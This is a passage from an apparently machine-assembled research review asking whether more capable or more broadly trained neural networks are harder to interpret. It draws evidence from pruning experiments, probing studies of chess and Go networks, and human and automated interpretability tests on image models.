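As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the result, networks increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the overall trend, because it was applied to the best match across layers. They consider wider convergence an open question.

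*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used untrained models as a control, much as Heap and colleagues used random networks. Across language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, average similarity was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity may therefore come from shared architecture, and training seems to make models less alike. The size of the gap is uncertain because the similarity measure was among those most affected by the correction for width and depth. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, which suggests that agreement between models isn't a reliable sign that they represent reality well.

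Researchers also disagree about whether the number of tasks is what matters. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that networks must align strongly when they have found minimal solutions to the same hard task, and gives a much weaker guarantee for networks trained on different tasks. By that argument, a single hard task could restrict the possible solutions as much as broad training does. Huh and colleagues limit their own argument to systems that perform many tasks well. They accept that a system for predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane might use efficient shortcuts detached from the rest of reality.

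None of these experiments measured whether people could understand the representations. Two networks could learn the same concepts even if no person has those concepts. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to make AI systems reason like people, so some convergence on human-like representations could come from developers' choices.

### Cutting a narrow network out of a broad one

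If broad training helps a network learn but gives researchers more to explain, an obvious remedy is to train broadly and then remove what the intended task doesn't require. Michaud and colleagues first tried this on small networks that had learned two separate families of odd-or-even problems. They pruned the neurons that mattered least to one family, then briefly retrained the networks on that family.

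The networks often used some of the same neurons for both families. When the researchers pruned as far as they could without losing the first family, the networks could often still do some of the second. The amount of overlap varied greatly with the random starting weights, even between networks of the same size and training, and in some networks pruning removed the second family completely.

Further training with a penalty on unnecessary neurons worked better:

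penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of each neuron)

The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the square root treats each neuron's weights as a block, the penalty favours setting all of a neuron's weights to zero over shrinking every weight a little. In the example Michaud and colleagues illustrate, dense connections became sparse. They could then prune more neurons without losing the first family, and could not recover the second at any level of pruning.

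On more natural tasks, pruning was an efficient way to make a narrow network. The researchers compared pingpruning with training from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs, as ways to get networks that recognise only even handwritten digits. Only pruning consistently reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, to specialise in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning worked much better than the alternatives, though they call that finding tentative.

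But after some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so efficient pruning does not mean that Michaud and colleagues had found the part of the model responsible for Python. Apparently, either the relevant features were spread across many neurons or the method could not identify the right ones. They also used a simple pruning method and did not test what else the specialised models could still do, so a model that is good at Python might have kept much of its unrelated knowledge.

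The pruning experiments also did not measure whether the pruned models were easier to interpret. A smaller network has fewer neurons to explain, but superposition could make each one represent a mix of more features. A fair test would compare a broad model with its pruned version at equal skill in Python, and measure both how clear individual features are and how many parts are needed to account for that skill.

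The result would also bear on a question that Michaud and colleagues leave open, which is whether a broad model's skill comes from many separate circuits for particular tasks or from a single general algorithm. If the circuits are separate, it should be possible to move the ones for a single task into a small network. If the model uses a general algorithm, a narrow network might need most of the broad one's machinery to perform as well.

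## Do chess networks become harder to understand as they surpass human players?

A chess network's task stays equally narrow however well it plays, so chess can separate the effect of capability from the effect of breadth. If the capability explanation is right, human concepts should become harder to find inside a network as it overtakes the best human players, matching the final drop in Olah's curve. People should also struggle to learn the concepts the network uses instead.

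### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. The search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves before the program chooses its next move.

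In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict chess concepts from each of the network's 20 layers at many points in its training. They took some concepts, including king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions. They also defined 116 narrower concepts, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured success by r², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that does no better than always guessing the average has an r² of 0.

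On the whole, human concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved, while its task and number of parameters stayed the same. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. By 64,000 training steps they reached an r² above 0.75 about halfway through the network, and their accuracy levelled off at around 128,000 steps, although training continued to a million. In matches, the version at 64,000 steps was about 350 Elo points stronger than the one at 32,000, and the version at 128,000 was a further 120 to 150 points stronger. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

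The probe results also matched an expert's view of the games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought it first learned what the pieces are worth, then how to keep its king safe, and then which attacks would succeed. When McGrath and colleagues used human concepts to predict the network's value output, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 or later.

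A few concepts became harder to read during training. After about 100,000 training steps, probes on the later layers got worse at predicting Stockfish's measure of material imbalance. In the trained network, threats and the difference in material were easiest to read from an early layer and much harder from later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for an intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

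A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to alien concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's score were furthest off. In the 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

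McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 factors to look for concepts that weren't on their list. One factor in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. They may represent concepts that people lack, but they may also be hard to explain because the researchers used the wrong number of factors or because the later layers no longer match the board square by square.

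The list of concepts is also dated. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of another chess network, still used Stockfish 8's formula from 2016. Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023, so current versions don't have one. Tests based on the 2016 formula would miss a network's use of any idea that players have learned since.

A larger limitation is that AlphaZero is superhuman only when it uses search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists its network at 1,620 Elo when it plays its most probable move, and at 1,853 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't translate exactly into human ones, but grandmasters typically have ratings above 2,500. McGrath and colleagues therefore found human concepts in only one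 component of a superhuman program. Their finding might not hold for a network that outplayed grandmasters without search.

### Unfamiliar concepts and alien ones

A concept that people lack is merely unfamiliar, not alien, if they can learn it with good teaching. The Berlin defence, a reply to a common opening, shows how an unfamiliar idea could be mistaken for an alien one. Players long considered it slightly worse for Black than the usual reply, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. Two of four AlphaZero training runs came to prefer it. Players of an earlier generation might have found that choice baffling, but it is now fashionable.

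*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether someone has understood a superhuman chess concept by asking them to predict it in new positions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran a similar experiment with four of the world's best players. To find concepts that people might not know, they first compared two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 Elo points apart and kept only positions where the two preferred different moves.

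For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied this condition at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ denotes the activations at one step of the chosen line, and z⁻ those at the same step of a rejected line. A direction that meets the condition represents something more present throughout the chosen line than in the rejected one, such as active pieces. Many directions might meet it, and Schut and colleagues chose the sparsest. Because the method compares lines from the search, it can find ideas that unfold over several moves, unlike McGrath and colleagues' probes.

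Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. This student network trained on positions that illustrated the concept, with the full-strength network's move probabilities as the answers, and then chose moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was novel. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations from AlphaZero's games than from activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

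Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters, but many of the rest may have failed because they were already familiar or fitted only the position they came from, rather than because people couldn't understand them. The experiment also can't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters discarded whatever another network could not learn.

Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new ones. A correct answer was the move that AlphaZero chose. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

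| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. But the numbers are small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so practice alone could explain some of the gain.

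In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, which weakens the defence of Black's king. In one of the lines that follow, White can give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and continue developing pieces. The new idea is to combine this familiar way of provoking a pawn with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

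Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may take more examples to learn. They also think that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces, perhaps because it never learned the rules of thumb that people learn as beginners.

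These concepts therefore seem unfamiliar but within human understanding. They combine ideas that already have names, and at least some can be learned from a few examples. But the students were among the strongest players in the world. An interpretability researcher who plays at club level might learn nothing from the same puzzles, and would then find the network hard to understand in practice.

### Do later layers become alien?

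*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It studied a 270-million-parameter, 18-layer transformer that plays without search. On Monroe and Chalmers' scale the transformer rates 2,299, well above AlphaZero's network alone. Lomasov and colleagues give it 2,750, which shows how much ratings depend on the scale.

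They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts, including the knight outpost (a secure square deep in enemy territory). The concepts came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts labelled by theme. Their best method was about 80–85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, where guessing would score about 50%. They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking, and describe the later ones as "alien".

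The experiment can't support that conclusion, because all the layers belong to one network with one level of skill. A simpler explanation for the decline across layers is that the final layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used a knight outpost to evaluate that move, it may no longer need to represent the outpost. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for threats and material, which are among the first things a beginner learns.

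Two of the three probing methods used only one of the network's 79 tokens, the one for the move under consideration, so information about the rest of the board could still be present in the other tokens. The third method used every token and also showed a decline, which counts against that possibility. But it performed worse overall than the other two despite having more information, so it may have been a poor probe.

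AlphaZero provides a counterexample. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts from the same test suite in the last layer that AlphaZero's move and value outputs share. The directions they found ranked unseen positions correctly 92% of the time, and 90% of the time in a layer that serves only the choice of move. This result could still fit the capability explanation, which predicts that a weaker player's concepts should be easier to read, because AlphaZero's network is the weaker of the two without search. But the two networks also differ in architecture and training. Schut and colleagues' probes could use 16,384 activations covering the whole board, whereas the two simpler methods Lomasov and colleagues used had 1,024 for a single token.

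Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. They report that the accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell by 10–20%, though their table shows drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. They take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. It may, but it also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. Its concepts were therefore harder to read where it was less skilled, which is the opposite of the alien-concepts prediction.

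A better control would help with comparisons between layers. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, and repeated each test on boards with their cells scrambled in a fixed way. It then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. If a layer makes every pattern hard to read, accuracy falls on both sets of boards, so a fall in the difference between them is better evidence that the network has lost a human concept.

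### Raising skill without changing the weights

Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players, allows a cleaner comparison because it takes the player's Elo rating as an input. Researchers can therefore change how well it plays without changing any of its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2,500 in a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers. At each rating, Litman disabled the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is then:

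average depth = Σ(layer × effect) ÷ Σ(effect)

For moves that fork the king and queen, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers for pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. The average rose with each 100-point increase in Elo. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, and so did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network became less likely to play them. So growing confidence in a good move can't explain the whole effect.

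Higher skill mostly added to the computation. One early head had about the same effect on forks at every rating, while the effects of two later heads on knight forks grew four- to eightfold as the rating rose. At a rating of 2,500, those two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect. One is fairly easy to describe, because it links valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could fork them. The other follows a similar but more diffuse pattern that Litman found harder to explain.

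Litman measured where the computation happens, not how hard it is to understand. Still, a network that relies on more specialised heads probably takes more total effort to explain, even if each head is clear. The shift can also mislead anyone who compares weak and strong play by probing a single layer. As skill rises, a concept that the network now computes one layer later might seem to have disappeared.

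Maia-3 can't test the alien-concepts prediction itself, because it learned from human games and the skill levels Litman studied stop at about grandmaster. The same method would be more informative on a network whose skill setting went beyond the best human players.

### What people can read in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and its recent networks play at grandmaster level without search. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied one of these networks, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and it won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Lin and colleagues replaced each part of the network with a sparse version, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that imitates the part's output using a few features at a time. These replacements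 explained more than 60% of the variance in every layer but left a substantial share unexplained.

Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation. Features from the network's ordinary neuron layers averaged 4.15 and those from its attention layers 3.73, compared with 2.05 for single neurons. A network that plays at grandmaster level can therefore contain many features that look clear to people, provided researchers have the right tool to extract them.

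The raters were far weaker than the network, with chess ratings above 2,100, 2,000 and 1,000. If a feature tracked an idea they did not know, its activity would probably have looked inconsistent to them, so the scores might be too low. But the features they could read were fairly simple, with an average complexity of 2.25 out of 5 for the neuron layers and 2.54 for attention. High scores for simple features are little evidence of whether the network also has advanced concepts that people lack.

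Lin and colleagues then wrote explicit rules for 21 of the features and checked them against the network's activity. The table gives some examples.

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has a knight on this square | 100% | 100% |
| A bishop can reach this square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The network's preferred move ends on this square | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
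| The network's preferred move starts from this square | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The last feature in the table is inactive on most of the squares that fit its description, so it probably responds to a narrower kind of starting square that Lin and colleagues did not identify. They think the dictionary has split one concept across several features in most such cases. The simplest features had the most accurate descriptions, and the tactical ones were generally harder to describe.

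Lin and colleagues traced one of BT4's mistakes to the network's overestimating the importance of defence. White had checkmate in one move, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing an apparently unrelated white pawn from the board raised the checkmating move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn, while leaving the pawn in place, had almost the same effect. Few people could beat BT4, but this weakness was easy to explain in ordinary chess terms.

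Explaining all of the network's play would take much more work. When Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, the two sets shared only 7% of their features on average. An explanation of one move may therefore not help much in explaining another. Some features also remained uninterpretable, and language models could not explain them reliably.

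Other researchers have found familiar chess ideas in similar networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks and pins, and for lesser-known patterns. Monroe and Chalmers examined a network with 243 million parameters that is slightly stronger without search than the one Lomasov and colleagues studied. Most of its attention heads follow how a particular piece moves. In one position the network correctly expected a draw because Black could build a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break through, whereas Stockfish considered 11 billion positions and still judged White to be winning easily. Monroe and Chalmers consider their network's understanding closer to a person's than that of conventional engines, so a stronger network doesn't necessarily move further from human concepts.

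None of these studies applied the same tools to a weaker network of the same design, so they cannot show whether difficulty rises with skill. Researchers could make that comparison with Lin and colleagues' method by extracting features from several stages of one network's training and asking strong players to rate them without knowing which stage they came from. If the capability explanation is right, the ratings should start to fall once the network overtakes the raters.

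Explaining a strong program's moves to players is a separate problem that remains difficult. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models, four of them frontier models, and found that their explanations of an engine's moves often relied on superficial observations. The study scored each explanation by how well its ideas distinguished good from bad in other positions. An explanation could score well, and help people play better, without describing how the engine reached its decision.

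### Evidence from Go

Go has produced less evidence, although superhuman Go programs inspired much of the talk of alien concepts. One difficulty is that Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's old formula to supply a list of concepts. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) takes its concepts from players' own words instead. It collected 10,000 games with move-by-move comments and trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activations, which Go terms a commentator would use.

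*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) studies KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top Go players, by breaking the network's evaluation of a position into interactions. In the simplest case, an interaction is a group of stones that affects the evaluation only when all of them are on the board. Ten stones can form more than a thousand groups, but only a small share of the interactions had a noticeable effect, so a short list of them could account for most of an evaluation.

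The items on that list were hard to interpret because most of the interactions involved many stones at once. Go players have names for many small patterns, but the joint effect of many stones is difficult to describe or remember. These interactions are the closest that the research on Go comes to a measurable version of an alien concept. But they may have little to do with superhuman skill, because a weak network could also depend on large, untidy combinations of stones. Repeating the analysis on successive versions of KataGo would show whether the interactions involve more stones as its play improves.

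## What do image models show about size, training and accuracy?

Olah based his curve partly on image models. They are convenient to study because researchers have trained hundreds of them at different sizes and on different pictures, and almost anyone can judge whether a set of photographs has something in common. Most research in this area compares methods of explanation instead of models, as Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) complain in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*. A few studies do compare models and test Olah's informal ranking of AlexNet and InceptionV1 more systematically.

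### Counting the concepts that neurons detect

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared networks by counting the concepts their neurons detect. They assembled pictures with detailed labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well those places matched each concept:

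IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, dogs cover 160 and the two areas share 10, the IoU is 10 ÷ 250, or 0.04. Bau and colleagues counted any neuron above that level as a detector. The standard is lenient, but other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks. A network's score was the number of different concepts that neurons in its last convolutional layer detected.

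*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to five designs. ResNet detected the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so its place above AlexNet matches the order Olah described. Deeper networks generally scored higher. But a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept, and VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons.

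The researchers tested width separately by enlarging AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons. The wider network detected many more concepts, although its accuracy was about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more concepts, perhaps because the network already had a detector for every concept that helps with its task. The experiment is weak evidence about parameter count, because the researchers also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, which hold most of its parameters, and this left the wider network with far fewer parameters than the original.

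Two equally capable networks can also differ greatly in how easy their neurons are to interpret. Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to replace the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with mixtures of one another. A rotation loses no information, so the next layer can undo it and leave the network's outputs unchanged. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%. The original features still exist as directions in the rotated layer, but no longer line up with single neurons.

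Something similar may happen in ordinary training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's activations, barely changed AlexNet's accuracy (50.5% instead of 50.0%) but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network easily rotate its features away from individual neurons during training.

Networks trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, detected more concepts than networks trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet, even though ImageNet has 1,000 categories and the scene datasets had only 205 or 365. A kitchen contains many objects, and detecting them helps to identify the room. The number of categories is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts a task requires.

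Zhou and colleagues also examined networks that learned without human labels, on tasks such as colouring in grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles. These networks, nearly all of which used the AlexNet design, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network, which received only grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors. Across all the networks, those with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on new sets of pictures. But when Bau and colleagues plotted accuracy against object detectors, networks trained with and without labels formed separate clusters, so the trend may mostly reflect the kind of training.

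### Predicting what activates a neuron

Network Dissection misses any clear concept that is not on its list. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided lists by asking people to predict a neuron's behaviour. Each participant saw nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new pictures, one of each kind, activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons in nine networks and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

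Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. None was clearer than the smallest, GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters, compared with 89 million for the largest, ConvNeXt-B. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger networks might benefit from less superposition. More training data did not help either. For two designs, versions trained on 400 million captioned pictures were no clearer than versions trained on about a million ImageNet pictures.

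The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks did not get higher interpretability scores. When the examples were synthetic images, which the researchers generated to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, scores fell as accuracy rose.

A score of 80% overstates how well participants understood the neurons, because the new pictures came from the extremes of each neuron's range. When the researchers took them from the 99th percentile of activation instead, scores dropped sharply in both networks they tested. Participants could often recognise what activates a neuron most but understood much less of its ordinary behaviour. The researchers also designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points between networks, so it could have missed a smaller effect of size.

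*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program to compare many more networks. The program measures how closely each new picture resembles the two sets of examples and chooses on that basis. Its scores for individual neurons correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used it to score more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Neurons were less interpretable on average in more accurate networks, and scores also fell as accuracy rose during training.

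The comparison during training holds size and task fixed, so it gives the capability explanation some support. But the program's scores depend on how alike a neuron's pictures look. A neuron for green backgrounds would score well. A neuron for things people sit on might score worse, since a stool and a sofa look quite different, yet its concept is just as easy to state. If training replaces neurons for visual features with neurons for concepts like this, scores could fall without the network's concepts becoming harder for people to understand.

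### A flaw in the matching task

People can sometimes pass the matching task without understanding the neuron. If the pictures that activate it least all show corn, and one of the new pictures does too, a participant can rule that picture out and choose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each neuron's range, which carry little or no information about it.

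Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to patches of a picture. In the original study, ResNet-50 had seemed slightly clearer, with 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. Using the new scores as baselines reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 beat its baseline by 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 beat its own by about 26.

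The reversed ranking is also uncertain, because a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, about 57% in each case, so the task probably can't distinguish these two networks.

Colin and colleagues did not measure baselines for the other seven networks. If those baselines vary as much, they could hide an effect of size in either direction, so the 2023 result is weaker evidence than it first appeared that size makes no difference. The automated scores may have the same flaw, because the program also compares new pictures with the least activating examples.

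Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that superposition affects some networks more than others. Comparing single neurons can therefore hide differences in how clear the networks' features are.

### Pointing at features and describing them

In a 2026 study, Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which participants had no wrong picture to rule out, and applied them to six vision transformers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each network and chose the features that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet pictures, nearly 6,000 in all. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

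For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. In one test, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of pixels with lower activation than the one they clicked, and on p_μ, the share with activation below the picture's average. For a click on an above-average pixel:

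score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) ÷ (1 − p_μ)

If 80% of the pixels have below-average activation and a participant clicks on one that is more active than 95% of the pixels, the score is 0.875. A pixel of exactly average activation scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, although a random click would average only 0.35 in this example because most pixels are below average.

In the other test, participants described the feature in their own words. A separate model that compares text with images scored each description's plausibility, meaning how well it fits the strongly activating photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives median scores for both measures and for localizability, the score for clicks, which is out of 100.

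| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled pictures | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled pictures | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

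The last four are foundation models, trained on large, varied datasets to serve many purposes. Colin and colleagues used versions about the same size as ViT-B, and all four scored below it on every measure. ViT-B also still led in plausibility when they tried six other models as scorers.

Its lead in localizability is less secure. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, the gap between ViT-B and DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP also overtook ViT-S, though DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind.

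Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ in size but share the same kind of training. ViT-B is twice as wide and has about four times as many parameters. Participants located its features more accurately and agreed more about what they were, while plausibility was nearly equal. Individual features in the larger network were thus no harder to understand, and may have been easier. But Colin and colleagues also gave it a dictionary twice as large, which may have raised its scores. With only one pair of networks, the scores could also differ for other reasons, and the tests do not measure the total effort of explaining either network.

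Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last in both localizability and agreement. A researcher who relied on a general sense of clarity, as Olah did for his curve, could also mistake confidence for understanding.

### Accuracy and locality

Colin and colleagues compared the three interpretability scores with performance on three benchmarks: classifying ImageNet pictures, labelling every pixel in a scene, and working out which patches belong to the same object. They found that none of the nine correlations was statistically significant and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

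Six networks are too few to establish that, because a correlation across six has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The six correlations for classification and pixel labelling were all negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. They are compatible both with no relationship and with the negative one that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks. Comparing individual networks gives better evidence that accuracy does not determine clarity. DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but score about eight points lower on localizability.

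Locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is within a picture, did correlate with interpretability. Colin and colleagues measured it as:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ ÷ ‖x‖₂) ÷ (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their activations and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. In a picture of four pixels, H is 0 if all four are equally active, 0.59 if two are equally active and the others are inactive, and 1 if only one is active. A network's average H correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

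When a feature is active only on bicycle wheels, people have a definite place to look, rather than having to guess what matters across a whole street. The way clicks are scored does not seem to create this pattern, because a click at the same percentile tends to score lower when activity is concentrated. However, the researchers tested several properties on the same six networks, so some were more likely to correlate strongly by chance.

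Zimmermann and colleagues found evidence against locality as a general explanation. They expected neurons with concentrated activity to be clearer, but within seven networks the correlation between local contrast and participants' scores ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14. Participants did not have to say where a neuron was active, and the study used neurons instead of autoencoder features, so the two results can both be right. Locality might help explain differences in clarity between networks without explaining differences between features in the same network.

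Networks also scored higher on interpretability when their representations matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were 0.84 to 0.85 for one set of judgements, but weaker and not significant for another. Matching people's finer judgements, such as how alike two butterflies are, had no clear relationship with interpretability.

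### Is generality to blame?

Colin and colleagues suggest that the generality of foundation models may push their representations away from concepts people can interpret. This would support the task-breadth explanation. They also suggest that these models may perform well partly because they have "superhuman" features, which would support the capability explanation.

Their case for generality is that the gap appears both in models trained on pictures with text and in models trained on pictures alone. They infer that neither kind of training causes the gap, which leaves broad pretraining as the common factor. But neither kind uses category labels. Training a network to distinguish a traffic light from a turtle directly rewards separate features for the two, and Zhou and colleagues found few object detectors in the networks they studied that were trained without labels. The lack of labels could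 therefore produce a gap even if the training pictures were no broader.

The test may also have favoured the supervised networks. Colin and colleagues used ImageNet pictures and selected features for their importance in ImageNet classification, which is probably close to what those networks had learned to do. A foundation model's clearest features might represent things that rarely appear in ImageNet.

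To isolate breadth, researchers could train two pairs of ViT-B models, one pair with labels and one without. In each pair, one model would train on a narrow image collection and the other on a broad collection of the same size. If breadth makes features harder to understand, the broadly trained model should score lower on interpretability in both pairs. Researchers would also need to keep diversity within each category the same, since more varied levels accompanied clearer features in CoinRun.

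The evidence for superhuman features is weaker. Colin and colleagues selected features that help to classify everyday objects and animals, which people already recognise well. Participants spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole experiment, so it could not distinguish concepts that people cannot understand from those that were just unfamiliar. A feature that mixes an object with its surroundings can also be hard to describe but still understandable. DINOv3 was one of the most capable of the six networks and also one of the two most interpretable foundation models, perhaps because its training encourages local features.

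### Do larger networks give better saliency maps?

A saliency map explains one decision rather than one feature. It colours each part of a picture according to how much that part affects the network's output. In the simplest version, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map might highlight the dog's head, but it does not show which features the network used.

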